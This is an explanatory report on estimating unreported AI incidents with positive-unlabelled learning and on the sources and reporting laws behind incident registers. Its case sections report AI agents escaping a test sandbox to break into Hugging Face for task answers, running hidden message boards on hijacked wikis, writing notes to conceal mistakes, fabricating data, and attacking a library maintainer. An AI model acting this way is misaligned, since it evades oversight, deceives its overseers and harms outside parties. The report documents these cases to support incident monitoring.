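# Estimating Unreported AI Incidents: Positive-Unlabelled Learning and Noise Correction from Epidemiology and Credit Scoring

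## The problem of blank incident records

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count both harm events and near misses, but note that no definition was generally accepted by July 2025. Companies, governments and volunteers record incidents. Engineers use the records to prevent repeat failures, and insurers can use them to price risk. Some organisations have incidents that they never report, so a missing report doesn't show that nothing happened. Estimating unreported incidents means using statistics to work out how many incidents are missing from a record and where they probably occurred. Most of the methods come from epidemiology, credit scoring and research on data breaches.

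Suppose a regulator has a list of 10,000 deployments, each being one AI system used by one organisation over a stated period, here a year. Of these, 190 have a reported incident and the other 9,810 are blank. The regulator can carry out only a few hundred inspections and must choose which deployments to inspect. An insurer with the same list must set a premium for every deployment. Both have to decide what the blanks mean. The obvious first calculation, reports divided by deployments, counts each blank as a year without an incident.

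A blank in an incident register can hide a serious event. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but Californian officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A register of mandatory Californian reports would therefore omit an incident that appears in a European one. Late reporting also leaves temporary blanks. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia's government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal. An Australian register would have had no entry for the breach during that month.

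Insurers have even less data. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI, who are the brokers' clients, barely appear. Those companies may run their systems safely, or they may not report their incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on insuring AI agents, suggests that underreporting probably far outweighs the extra reports that press attention brings.

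Health authorities, lenders and breach researchers met the same problem earlier, because they too work from records that depend on somebody's decision. A patient enters a disease registry only after deciding to see a doctor, who must then make the diagnosis and send in the form. Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, work through a case in which 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those seek care, and 55% of those who seek care end up in the official count. Multiply the three shares and 1,000 recorded cases stand for about 3,400 infections. A lender sees repayment or default only where it granted the loan, as Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain, so every refused applicant is a blank. (The lender is better off in one respect: among accepted applicants it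 sees good outcomes as well as bad ones, whereas an incident register contains no confirmed clean deployments at all.)

*Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) separates publicly reported data breaches from those that companies disclosed only to the people affected, those they detected but kept to themselves, and those they never noticed. Four US states whose attorneys general publish notification letters accounted for about 40% of the breaches on a national list in 2014, though they had only 14% of the country's firms. Researchers have estimated the reported share for some kinds of event. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 41% of ransomware attacks on large Dutch companies and 40% of those on medium-sized ones were reported to the police.

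### Counting, ranking and explaining

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into description, prediction and causal inference, because each needs its own data and assumptions. Blank incident records raise a question of each kind, and people who work with them easily confuse one question with another.

*How many incidents went unreported?* is a descriptive question. The answer is one number for the whole list, or one per sector, and doesn't require knowing about any particular organisation. An inspector who visited 500 of 10,000 deployments, chosen at random, could estimate the total fairly well and still have little idea which of the other 9,500 had an incident.

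Identifying which deployments probably had an incident is a prediction task, and the answer is a ranking of the deployments with blank records. According to Hernán and colleagues, a prediction task needs a large dataset of inputs and outputs, an algorithm that maps inputs to outputs, and a measure of success, often against a gold standard. An incident register lacks the outputs because it holds reports, which are an incomplete record of incidents. An algorithm trained on it in the ordinary way learns to predict who reports. Its test results will still look fine, because the test data have the same blanks as the training data.

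An analyst who asks what causes incidents wants to know how many there would have been under different conditions, such as with a human reviewer checking every output. A complete register would not answer that. Hernán and colleagues give the example of heart patients, among whom an earlier hospital stay may predict death, though nobody would cut admissions to save lives. Data on human reviewers could mislead in a similar way. Organisations may assign reviewers to the riskiest systems, so that reviewed systems have more incidents. Reviewers also notice incidents that would otherwise be missed, which increases the number of reports. Filling in the blank records correctly would remove the bias from reporting, but not the bias from assigning reviewers to riskier systems.

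### Notation

Each deployment has a true status Y, equal to 1 if it had an incident in the period and 0 if it had none. It also has a reported status S, equal to 1 if the register contains at least one incident for it and 0 if its line is blank. Its features x are the facts the analyst has for every deployment on the list, such as the sector, the number of users, or whether the public can use the system. The analyst knows x and S for every deployment, but knows Y only where S = 1.

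| | S = 1 (reported) | S = 0 (unlabelled) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Y = 1 (had an incident)** | Reported incident: πc | Hidden positive: π(1 − c) | π |
| **Y = 0 (had none)** | 0 | Clean deployment: 1 − π | 1 − π |
| **All** | πc | 1 − πc | 1 |

The entries are shares of all deployments. Three quantities govern them:

- Prevalence, π = P(Y = 1), is the share of deployments that had an incident.
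- Label frequency, c = P(S = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of those deployments for which somebody reported it.
- Reporting propensity, e(x) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, x), is the chance of a report when an incident happens at a deployment with features x.

Label frequency is the average of e(x) over the deployments that had an incident. The zero in the table is an assumption, namely that every report describes a real incident. Given that assumption, the share of deployments with a report is prevalence times label frequency, P(S = 1) = πc, an identity that *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, a tutorial from the Belgian university KU Leuven, sets out along with the definitions of c and e(x). The same product holds for deployments of any one kind:

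P(S = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | x) × e(x)

We can count the left side from the register, but both factors on the right are unknown. Nearly all the difficulty of the subject comes from having only one equation for these two unknowns.

A *classifier* is a rule, usually fitted to past cases by a computer, that uses the features of a new case to assign it to a class, here "had an incident" or "had none". Most classifiers first produce a *probability score* between 0 and 1 and then apply a cut-off. If the scores are well calibrated, about eight in every hundred deployments with a score of 0.08 had an incident. A *false negative* is a positive case that a person or rule has labelled negative. A hidden positive becomes a false negative when an analyst reads its blank as "no incident". Positive-unlabelled learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with tables like the one above, trains classifiers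 without treating blanks as negatives.

### An example register

Methods for finding hidden positives are hard to judge on real data because nobody knows the right answer. The numbers in the register below are invented, so the right answer is known. They do not describe any real country, sector or database.

It contains 4,000 public-facing deployments, such as a shop's customer chatbot, and 6,000 internal ones, such as a tool that sorts a company's invoices. One in ten of each kind had an incident. Reports cover 40% of the incidents at public-facing deployments and 5% of those at internal ones. Within each kind, every incident is equally likely to be reported.

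| | Public-facing | Internal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Had an incident | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| … and somebody reported it | 160 | 30 | 190 |
| … and nobody did (hidden positives) | 240 | 570 | 810 |
| Had no incident | 3,600 | 5,400 | 9,000 |
| Blank lines | 3,840 | 5,970 | 9,810 |
| True prevalence | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of incidents reported | 40% | 5% | 19% |

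So π is 0.10 and the label frequency c is 0.19. The label frequency is below the midpoint between 40% and 5% because most of the incidents happened at internal deployments, where few are reported.

Some evidence supports a gap between the two reporting rates, but not its size. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists acute, dramatic and consumer-facing harms among those most likely to reach a public database. Existing databases draw on media coverage and over-represent large English-speaking companies, a limitation that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges in its own data on 1,901 incidents. Disease reporting is similarly uneven. Across 32 pathogens and 52 countries, *Infectious Disease Underreporting Is Predicted by Country-Level Preparedness, Politics, and Pathogen Severity* links deadlier pathogens to higher reporting rates. The 40% rate happens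 to be close to what Meurs and colleagues found for ransomware, but the 5% rate is a guess.

### Reading the blanks as negatives

An analyst who treats every blank record as a clean deployment finds 190 incidents among 10,000 deployments, a prevalence of 1.9% when the true figure is 10%. This classification is 91.9% accurate, because it is right about the 190 reported incidents and the 9,000 clean deployments, but it misses 81% of the incidents.

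The comparison between groups is also wrong. The report rate is 4% for public-facing deployments (160 in 4,000) and 0.5% for internal ones (30 in 6,000). Public-facing AI therefore looks eight times as risky, although the true rates are equal. The factor of eight is the ratio of the two reporting propensities, 0.40 to 0.05. Even if internal deployments had incidents at twice the public-facing rate, 20% against 10%, their report rate would be 1%, and public-facing AI would still look four times as risky.

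Unequal diagnosis causes the same trouble in medicine. In *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) cite estimates that doctors diagnose only about a quarter of true cases of intimate partner violence, and that this share differs between racial groups. They are concerned that low diagnosis in one group can hide a real disparity. In the example register, low reporting in one group instead makes a disparity appear where none exists.

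Both errors cost money. Suppose each incident costs an insurer $50,000 (another invented figure). On the naive reading, premiums that just cover the expected loss come to $2,000 for a public-facing deployment and $250 for an internal one, or $9.5 million over the whole list, but the 1,000 incidents cost $50 million. A policy also gives its holder a new reason to report incidents, so the insurer can't count on unreported incidents never becoming claims.

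The regulator makes a less obvious mistake. Guided by the report rates, it sends its inspectors to public-facing deployments with blank lines, but unreported incidents are more common among blank internal lines. Of the 3,840 blank public-facing lines, 240 (6.3%) have an unreported incident. The share is 9.5% among the 5,970 blank internal lines, because fewer of the incidents there have been reported. Three hundred inspections would find about 19 unreported incidents on the public-facing side and about 29 on the internal side.

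An analyst cannot detect the mistake from the register alone. In a second, hypothetical register, every organisation reports every incident, and 160 public-facing and 30 internal deployments had one. Prevalence there is 1.9%, c is 1 and the eightfold risk is real. An analyst who sees only features and reports cannot tell the two registers apart. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove that when two cases produce the same distribution of data, no estimation method can converge on the right answer in both, however much data of that kind it has. With enough data, such a method would have to give a figure close to 10% almost every time in the first case and close to 1.9% almost every time in the second, although the data follow the same distribution in both. No single figure is close to both, so the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and they cannot both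 approach 1. Data on ten million deployments would fix the report rates of 4% and 0.5% to several decimal places, but prevalence could still be anywhere from 1.9% to 100%.

Statisticians would say that the register does not *identify* prevalence, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not fix its value. Researchers who study real AI behaviour have the same problem. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects apparent cases of AI scheming from posts on the social network X, concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the recorded one, but that it is impossible to say by how much without the developers' internal monitoring data. Sosa and Betancourt list the possible remedies as new information about how the data were collected, stronger assumptions, outside evidence, estimating a different quantity, or giving a range instead of a single value. The regulator could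 get outside evidence by inspecting a random sample of blank lines, or from a second list of incidents compiled by an independent source. A stronger assumption might be that every incident is equally likely to be reported, which is false in the example register.

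## Assembling the records: deployments, incidents and reports

The regulator in the example starts with a finished table with one row per deployment, a few features, and a mark where somebody reported an incident. Nobody publishes such a table for AI in general, so an analyst has to build one by choosing a unit and a period, defining an incident, finding a list of deployments, collecting reports and matching each report to a row. Each of these steps can change prevalence, label frequency or both before any statistical correction begins.

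### Unit and period

The example register counts deployments with at least one incident, so a chatbot that gave dangerous advice forty times in a year counts the same as one that gave it once. This loses information, but public reports rarely support a finer count. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases drawn mostly from the press, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025. Six concern individual people, three describe safety tests, and three are composite accounts, one of which rests on a statement by OpenAI about the number of its users. They estimate that the 12 entries cover between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, so the number of conversations is known much less precisely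 than the number of entries.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend writing out the full question before counting anything, in the form "Among [subjects] that [are exposed to the risk], how many [events] per [period]?" For the example register, the question would be "Among the AI systems on the regulator's list that were in use during the year, how many had at least one incident?"

Prevalence rises with the length of the period each line covers. Suppose no deployment in the example register had more than one incident. Splitting the year into halves gives 20,000 lines but still 1,000 incidents, so π falls from 10% to 5% even though the systems' behaviour is the same.

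The analyst also needs a rule for dating incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues distinguish the date when the harm began from the date under which a database lists the case. Where they knew both dates, the listed date was later by a median of 117 days, and for a quarter of the incidents it was later by 485 days or more, which puts it in a different year.

A case from 2026 shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. A model made by the AI company Anthropic submitted visa forms from May to August, and the company disclosed this in October. A quarterly register would place the case in the second quarter if it dates incidents by their start, and in the fourth if it dates them by disclosure. A register closed on 30 September would have missed the case. Compilers must also choose whether to count four months of submissions as one incident or many. The AI Incident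 Database treats a continuous episode as one incident and includes later lawsuits and investigations in it. The number of incidents doesn't matter for a register that records only whether a deployment had any, but an episode that runs across two periods should mark the deployment as positive in both.

### What counts as an incident

The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly have done so. A near miss is therefore a hazard. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, because they reveal the same failures before anyone gets hurt.

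The wider definition lowers the reported share, since a near miss has no victim to complain about it. Suppose that 300 of the 400 public-facing incidents in the example register did harm, but only 100 of the 600 internal ones did. At reporting rates of 40% and 5% respectively, the harmful incidents produce 125 reports. Prevalence is then 4% and label frequency about 31% if only harmful incidents count, compared with 10% and 19% if near misses count too. The deployments and reporting behaviour are the same in both cases, so an analyst who borrows a reported share from another study has to check that the study used the same definition.

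A definition also needs a standard of proof. Allmendinger and colleagues exclude harms that people only fear but include harms alleged in a lawsuit or complaint, and some of those allegations will turn out to be wrong. The three safety tests among the chatbot entries raise a similar problem, because a tester who gets a harmful answer from a chatbot has found a fault without necessarily putting any user at risk. Including either kind of case weakens the assumption that every report describes a real incident, which is the basis for the zero in the earlier table of shares.

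Some incidents have no single system at fault. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises draft European guidance for assuming that one system fails on one occasion, when some of the gravest risks come from interactions between several systems. The natural rule for a register of deployments is to mark every deployment that took part, which produces more positive entries than events.

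### The list of deployments

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the lack of a list of deployments the denominator problem. A rate is the number of harms divided by the number of opportunities for harm, and for most uses of AI nobody knows the number of opportunities. If reported harms double in a year, the count alone doesn't show whether systems are failing more often, people are detecting or reporting more harms, or there are twice as many systems.

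Self-driving vehicles are the exception. Regulators can compare crashes per million miles between companies because there are crash counts for the numerator and vehicle registrations, miles driven and hours of autonomous driving for the denominator. Hiring software is more typical. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but the number of affected decisions is unknown because employers don't have to disclose when they use AI in screening, vendors don't report volumes, and no regulator tracks automated hiring decisions at scale.

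Hospitals pose a different problem because analysts can defend three denominators that give very different rates for the same harms. An analyst could count every output a model produces, but one hospital stay may generate hundreds that no clinician looks at. Counting the decisions in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation would be more meaningful, but most electronic health records do not flag them. Patient encounters in which any AI system was active are the easiest to estimate, but counting them gives a trivial use the same weight as a decisive one.

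The methods in later sections need a record of each deployment and its features, as well as a denominator. A total of 10,000 deployments would be enough to turn an estimated number of incidents into a rate, but not to rank the deployments with no reported incident. Miles driven are an excellent denominator, but they don't provide records of individual deployments.

Some partial lists of deployments exist. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and the Dutch government runs a public register of the algorithms its agencies use. Both are close to being lists of deployments, but they cover only government. The US Food and Drug Administration lists the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, but not which hospitals use them. The database of high-risk systems planned under the EU AI Act will have a similar gap, because providers must register their products but the only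 users who must register are public bodies. An insurer has an easier task because it already has a list of its policyholders and can ask about their AI systems on the application form.

An incomplete list of deployments leads to an undercount of those with incidents, even when the estimated prevalence is right. If the regulator's list lacked 1,500 of the 6,000 internal deployments, a perfect method would still find a prevalence of 10%, but would put the number of deployments with incidents at 850 instead of 1,000. A list compiled from news about AI failures would be worse, because it would consist almost entirely of deployments with a reported incident and include few deployments without one to study.

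### Public incident databases

The analyst next needs reports to compare with the list, and three public databases supply most of them. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, which editors review and group into incidents. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository is also curated by hand and, as its name indicates, has a wider scope. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor clusters news reports into events.

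All three depend heavily on published accounts, so they usually miss a failure that a company noticed and quietly repaired. They also under-represent slow, diffuse harm, as Mengesha and colleagues note. The first two are curated by hand, which limits how many cases they can include. The OECD monitor includes far more, but it mixes harms with hazards and dates each event by the publication of a news report. AIAAIC sometimes gives only the month or year of an event.

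Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three, using records from January 2016 to early September 2026. The main difficulty was deciding which records described the same event, and they went about it in steps:

1. They joined records that shared an AI Incident Database number or a link to the same article.
2. A language model screened the OECD events that neither curated database covered, and kept those in which harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed to it. Ordinary malware and general IT failures did not qualify.
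3. A program collected records dated within 45 days of each other whose titles and summaries used similar words.
4. The language model divided each of these clusters into separate incidents. At this stage it could not merge two records from the curated databases, whose editors had already judged them to be different.
5. The model then compared pairs of curated records that looked alike, and pairs that the earlier steps might have split by mistake. Where it judged two records to be the same, it checked the pair twice more without access to its first verdict, and the majority decided.

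The result was 9,001 incidents. The two curated databases together account for 2,872, and the other 6,129 come from the OECD monitor alone. An analyst who relied on the curated databases would thus miss about two thirds of the incidents on public record, before even considering those that no database contains. (The overlap between databases can help to estimate that last group, as a later section explains.)

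The instructions told the model to keep records separate when in doubt, because a wrong merge deletes an incident while a missed merge leaves a duplicate. This makes a count of distinct incidents more likely to be too high than too low. Duplicates do less harm in a register of deployments, where two records of the same event at the same deployment mark only one entry.

### Companies' own filings

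A second possible source is the companies themselves. Firms listed on US stock exchanges must describe their material risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and are liable for misleading statements. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 compared such filings with the incident databases.

Allmendinger and colleagues found that in 2,230 of their 9,001 incidents, the provider or user of the system was a company that files with the SEC. They kept the 1,901 incidents with an annual filing in force beforehand and another regular filing afterwards. In half of these (950), the company did not disclose the kind of risk involved either before or after the incident. In another 845, it disclosed that kind of risk both before and after, often in wording general enough to fit almost anything. The company reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%.

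Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, used the AI Incident Database alone and fixed their main analyses in advance. Of 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to one of 21 US-listed companies. They then searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident. The filings identified four of the 307 incidents (1.3%), and for three more they mentioned a lawsuit or other legal consequence without properly describing the event. For 278 incidents the filings contained only general language about the technology or the type of harm, and for 22 they contained nothing related.

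Most of the incidents that companies disclosed to investors involved a reported financial effect or a court case. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its Cruise robotaxi business. To check their keyword search, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure and found nothing the search had missed. Finding no misses in 40 incidents is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 7%. Even at that rate, fewer than one incident in ten would have had a real disclosure.

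The two results agree more closely than their different samples would suggest. The first study also accepts a current filing that reports a consequence of the incident, such as a recall, so the closest figure in the second study is 7 of 307, or 2.3%. But large technology firms dominate both samples. Five companies account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents, and neither study can include private firms such as OpenAI, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

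Both studies show that SEC filings add very few reports to a register that already uses the news-based databases. The 1.7% figure is not the label frequency c, because the studies measure how often filings mention incidents that were already public. Label frequency is the share of all incidents, including secret ones, that anybody reports.

A company's silence in a filing also doesn't show that it broke a rule. Disclosure under securities law depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important, and a chatbot's bad answer may be trivial to a firm of Alphabet's size however much it hurt the person who received it. Neither paper infers a violation. Coding a missing disclosure as "failed to report" would assume a duty to disclose that may not have existed.

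### Reporting duties in late 2026

Laws that require incident reports could in principle supply what the press and the filings leave out. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU had such laws for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Several American states have since passed their own. The table lists the main European and American reporting duties and their statutory deadlines.

| | Who must report | Threshold | Deadline | Who receives it | In effect |
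|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025 |
| **EU AI Act, Article 73** | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | In practice, probably from December 2027 |
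| **California, SB 53** | Frontier AI developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Large frontier AI developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | From 2027 |

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). It does not cover near misses. The maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

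The date for high-risk systems moved during the year. In April, Santoro expected the European reporting rules to start in August 2026. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is not in those sections. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, so the duty will probably apply to few systems before then.

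The American thresholds are higher still. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

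The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Makers of self-driving vehicles report crashes to the road safety regulator. Listed companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents to the SEC, which has declined to write disclosure rules specific to AI. In health care, federal rules require descriptions of AI systems but not reports of their failures, and Santoro describes a pending proposal to withdraw some of these requirements.

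#### Two cases under these rules

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing two models, one of them unreleased, on a set of hacking tasks in an environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the tasks.

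Arnold and Llerena went through the definition that the three states share. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the first three categories. Under the fourth, getting around the restrictions might count as deception, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deceit. But the hardest element to satisfy was a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They concluded that the law arguably did not require a report, which fits the Californian officials' later reading. OpenAI notified the incident in Europe, but companies may not have to do the same for similar incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this incident was reportable there but that similar ones in future may not be. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations,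 but it is disputed whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment at all (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI filed no formal report under the same European duty on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The article says the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. A register built from formal reports would therefore include the other OpenAI incident but omit RubyGems, partly because of how someone interpreted the word "serious".

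Anthropic's visa forms fit the American definition even less well than the break-in does. Submitting a form causes no bodily injury and nothing close to a billion dollars in damage, and the remaining category requires evidence of both deception and catastrophic risk. A register that depended on the state laws would probably never include the case, but if it also collected companies' public statements, the case would have been added in October, two months after the last form was submitted.

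Even the reports that the laws produce are hard to use. European reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that none of these has a mandate to combine or publish them. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. The state laws require little more than a date and a short description. An outside analyst may therefore learn how many reports there were but be unable to link any of them to a deployment. New reporting duties also make it harder to compare incident counts over time. When New York's duty begins in 2027, any register that receives those reports may show more incidents because c has risen, even if incidents have not become more common.

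### Matching reports to deployments

A report changes the register only once the analyst has matched it to an entry, and often the analyst cannot do so confidently. Of the 1,389 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla started with, 398 named only individuals or generic actors such as "scammers", and another 400 named organisations that they could not identify with enough confidence, for a total of 57%. Failed matches also distort the mix of incident types. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected but only 8% of those they could match to a company's filings, largely because nobody knows which organisation was behind many of the scams and deepfakes.

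A failed match looks the same as an unreported incident in the register. If one in ten of the 190 reports in the example could not be matched, 19 lines would be left blank and the label frequency, c, would fall from 19% to 17.1%. For estimation, c is therefore the share of incidents with a report that the analyst could match.

When a report does name organisations, it may name several. In April 2026 hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to hand over Instagram accounts, and the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues would count only Meta, because they follow the EU AI Act, which defines the deployer as the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Ownership can also change, so Chincholikar and Chawla had to correct a case they had assigned to UnitedHealth, which bought the company responsible only after the incident.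 A second person independently matched 80 of their incidents, a sample that deliberately over-represented difficult ones, and agreed with the original match on 82.5%. All 14 disagreements concerned incidents with more than one listed company to choose from.

The Hugging Face break-in also needs such a rule. Hugging Face was the victim, but a program that searched reports for company names could easily mark one of Hugging Face's own deployments as positive. Under the coding rules of Allmendinger and colleagues, a provider that tests its own model before release counts as the deployer, so the incident belongs to OpenAI. But a list of systems on the market doesn't include internal tests of unreleased models. The analyst can rule such tests out of scope or try to list every developer's internal tests. Adding only the test that made the news would create a category in which every deployment has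 a reported incident, and any classifier trained on the register would learn to predict an incident for every internal test.

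## Why a record is blank: unreported incidents and mislabelled negatives

A failed match is the last of several ways an incident can go missing from a register. All 810 hidden positives in the example register look the same to the analyst, but they may have different causes. In some cases nobody noticed the incident. In others the organisation knew about it but kept quiet, judged in good faith that it did not count, or had not yet reported it.

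### From incident to register entry

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a funnel in which an incident must pass every filter to be counted in a public database. For a register of deployments, there are six filters. Somebody must detect the event, recognise it as an incident and judge that it meets a threshold. The organisation must then disclose it, a compiler must record it publicly, and the analyst must match it to the right deployment.

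A company can miss incidents even when it is looking for them. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had reached real computer systems during hacking exercises. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of 18 incidents involving AI agents, reports that a later review found a fourth case in transcripts the initial scan had missed. The fourth case was left out by mistake, since the company was searching for such cases and published the ones it found. Partial monitoring also delays detection. While OpenAI was training its GPT-5.6 Sol model, copies of the model wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes, and a monitor that covered 20% of the samples caught this six weeks later.

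People can also see an event without recognising it as an incident. In May 2026 an OpenAI model was asked for county earnings data and failed to obtain any. It supplied nine values anyway and described them as copied from a website's chart. OpenAI caught this in training, but a customer who received the same answer would have seen an ordinary table of figures. *Scheming in the wild* notes that less technical users may not find such behaviour worth mentioning. Professional teams can also miss warning signs, as when Hugging Face's security software linked the first signs of the July break-in but did not rate them serious enough to alert the on-call team.

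A reporting threshold can exclude an incident that the organisation knows all about. OpenAI admitted that its agents took over wiki sites to use as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) reports that the EU code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event. People can reasonably disagree about whether it should, and a blank record at this stage comes from that dispute over what counts as a reportable incident.

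*OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also stayed quiet about the wikis for weeks. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company knew about them before the Hugging Face break-in, partly because OpenAI's internet addresses visited one wiki just before all activity there stopped. The company acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after outside researchers had published it. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI had chosen not to report the incident, and the researchers' work meant that it was reported late rather than never.

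*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that American law leaves companies much of the choice about whether to disclose. Companies may stay silent for reasons other than guilt. Developers may be bound by confidentiality, and companies may fear that a detailed report would expose their intellectual property. The data in *Whose Risks Count?* do not show whether an incident missing from a company's filings cost the company nothing or had a cost it did not disclose.

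After an incident is disclosed, it still has to meet the inclusion rules of whoever compiles the records. *Deviant Machines* excludes incidents known only from press coverage, whereas the AI Incident Database draws mostly on the press. An incident described only in a newspaper could therefore appear in the AI Incident Database but not in *Deviant Machines*.

Matching an incident to a deployment can fail even when the whole event is public. One AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a programming library, after the volunteer rejected the agent's code. Nobody could have tied the post to a deployment until the agent's anonymous operator came forward. In another case, the research group Transluce found that AI agents had probed three public data providers for security flaws, but it could link only two of the attempts to OpenAI.

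| Stage at which the incident drops out | Usual kind of blank | What could fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Error | A second search |
| Recognition | Error | A reader who knows what to look for |
| Threshold | Dispute over definition | An agreed definition |
| Disclosure | Choice or delay | A stronger duty, discovery by outsiders, or time |
| Public recording | Dispute over scope, or delay | Another database with different rules, or time |
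| Matching | Error | Details that identify the operator |

The reporting propensity e(x) is the product of the six pass rates, each measured among the incidents that passed the stage before. Moderate differences at each stage can therefore multiply into a large gap. If the pass rate is 86% at every stage, about 40% of incidents reach the register, which is the public-facing rate in the example. At 61%, only about 5% do, which is the internal rate.

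Some incidents are likely to be missed at nearly every stage of reporting. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model, in a country where few people speak English, that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single claimant can afford to pursue the case, and no journalist covers it. The lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

### A misread test and a withheld incident

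Machine learning researchers have long studied "noisy" labels, which are sometimes wrong, and their standard case is an honest mistake. Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 1,000 of them have. The test detects 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people, so it misses 100 cases and raises 450 false alarms. The 100 missed cases are mislabelled negatives, because these people have the disease but tested negative. A second, equally accurate test with independent errors would miss only about 10 of them.

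A company that has decided to withhold an incident will probably give the same answer to a second questionnaire. It already knows what happened, so better measurement doesn't help.

This comparison suggests five differences that might justify treating the two problems separately:

- Errors in an incident register run one way only.
- Part of the truth is unsettled.
- Incidents cluster, because many deployments share a model.
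- The reporter gains from silence and reacts to scrutiny.
- The chance of a blank depends on the severity of the incident.

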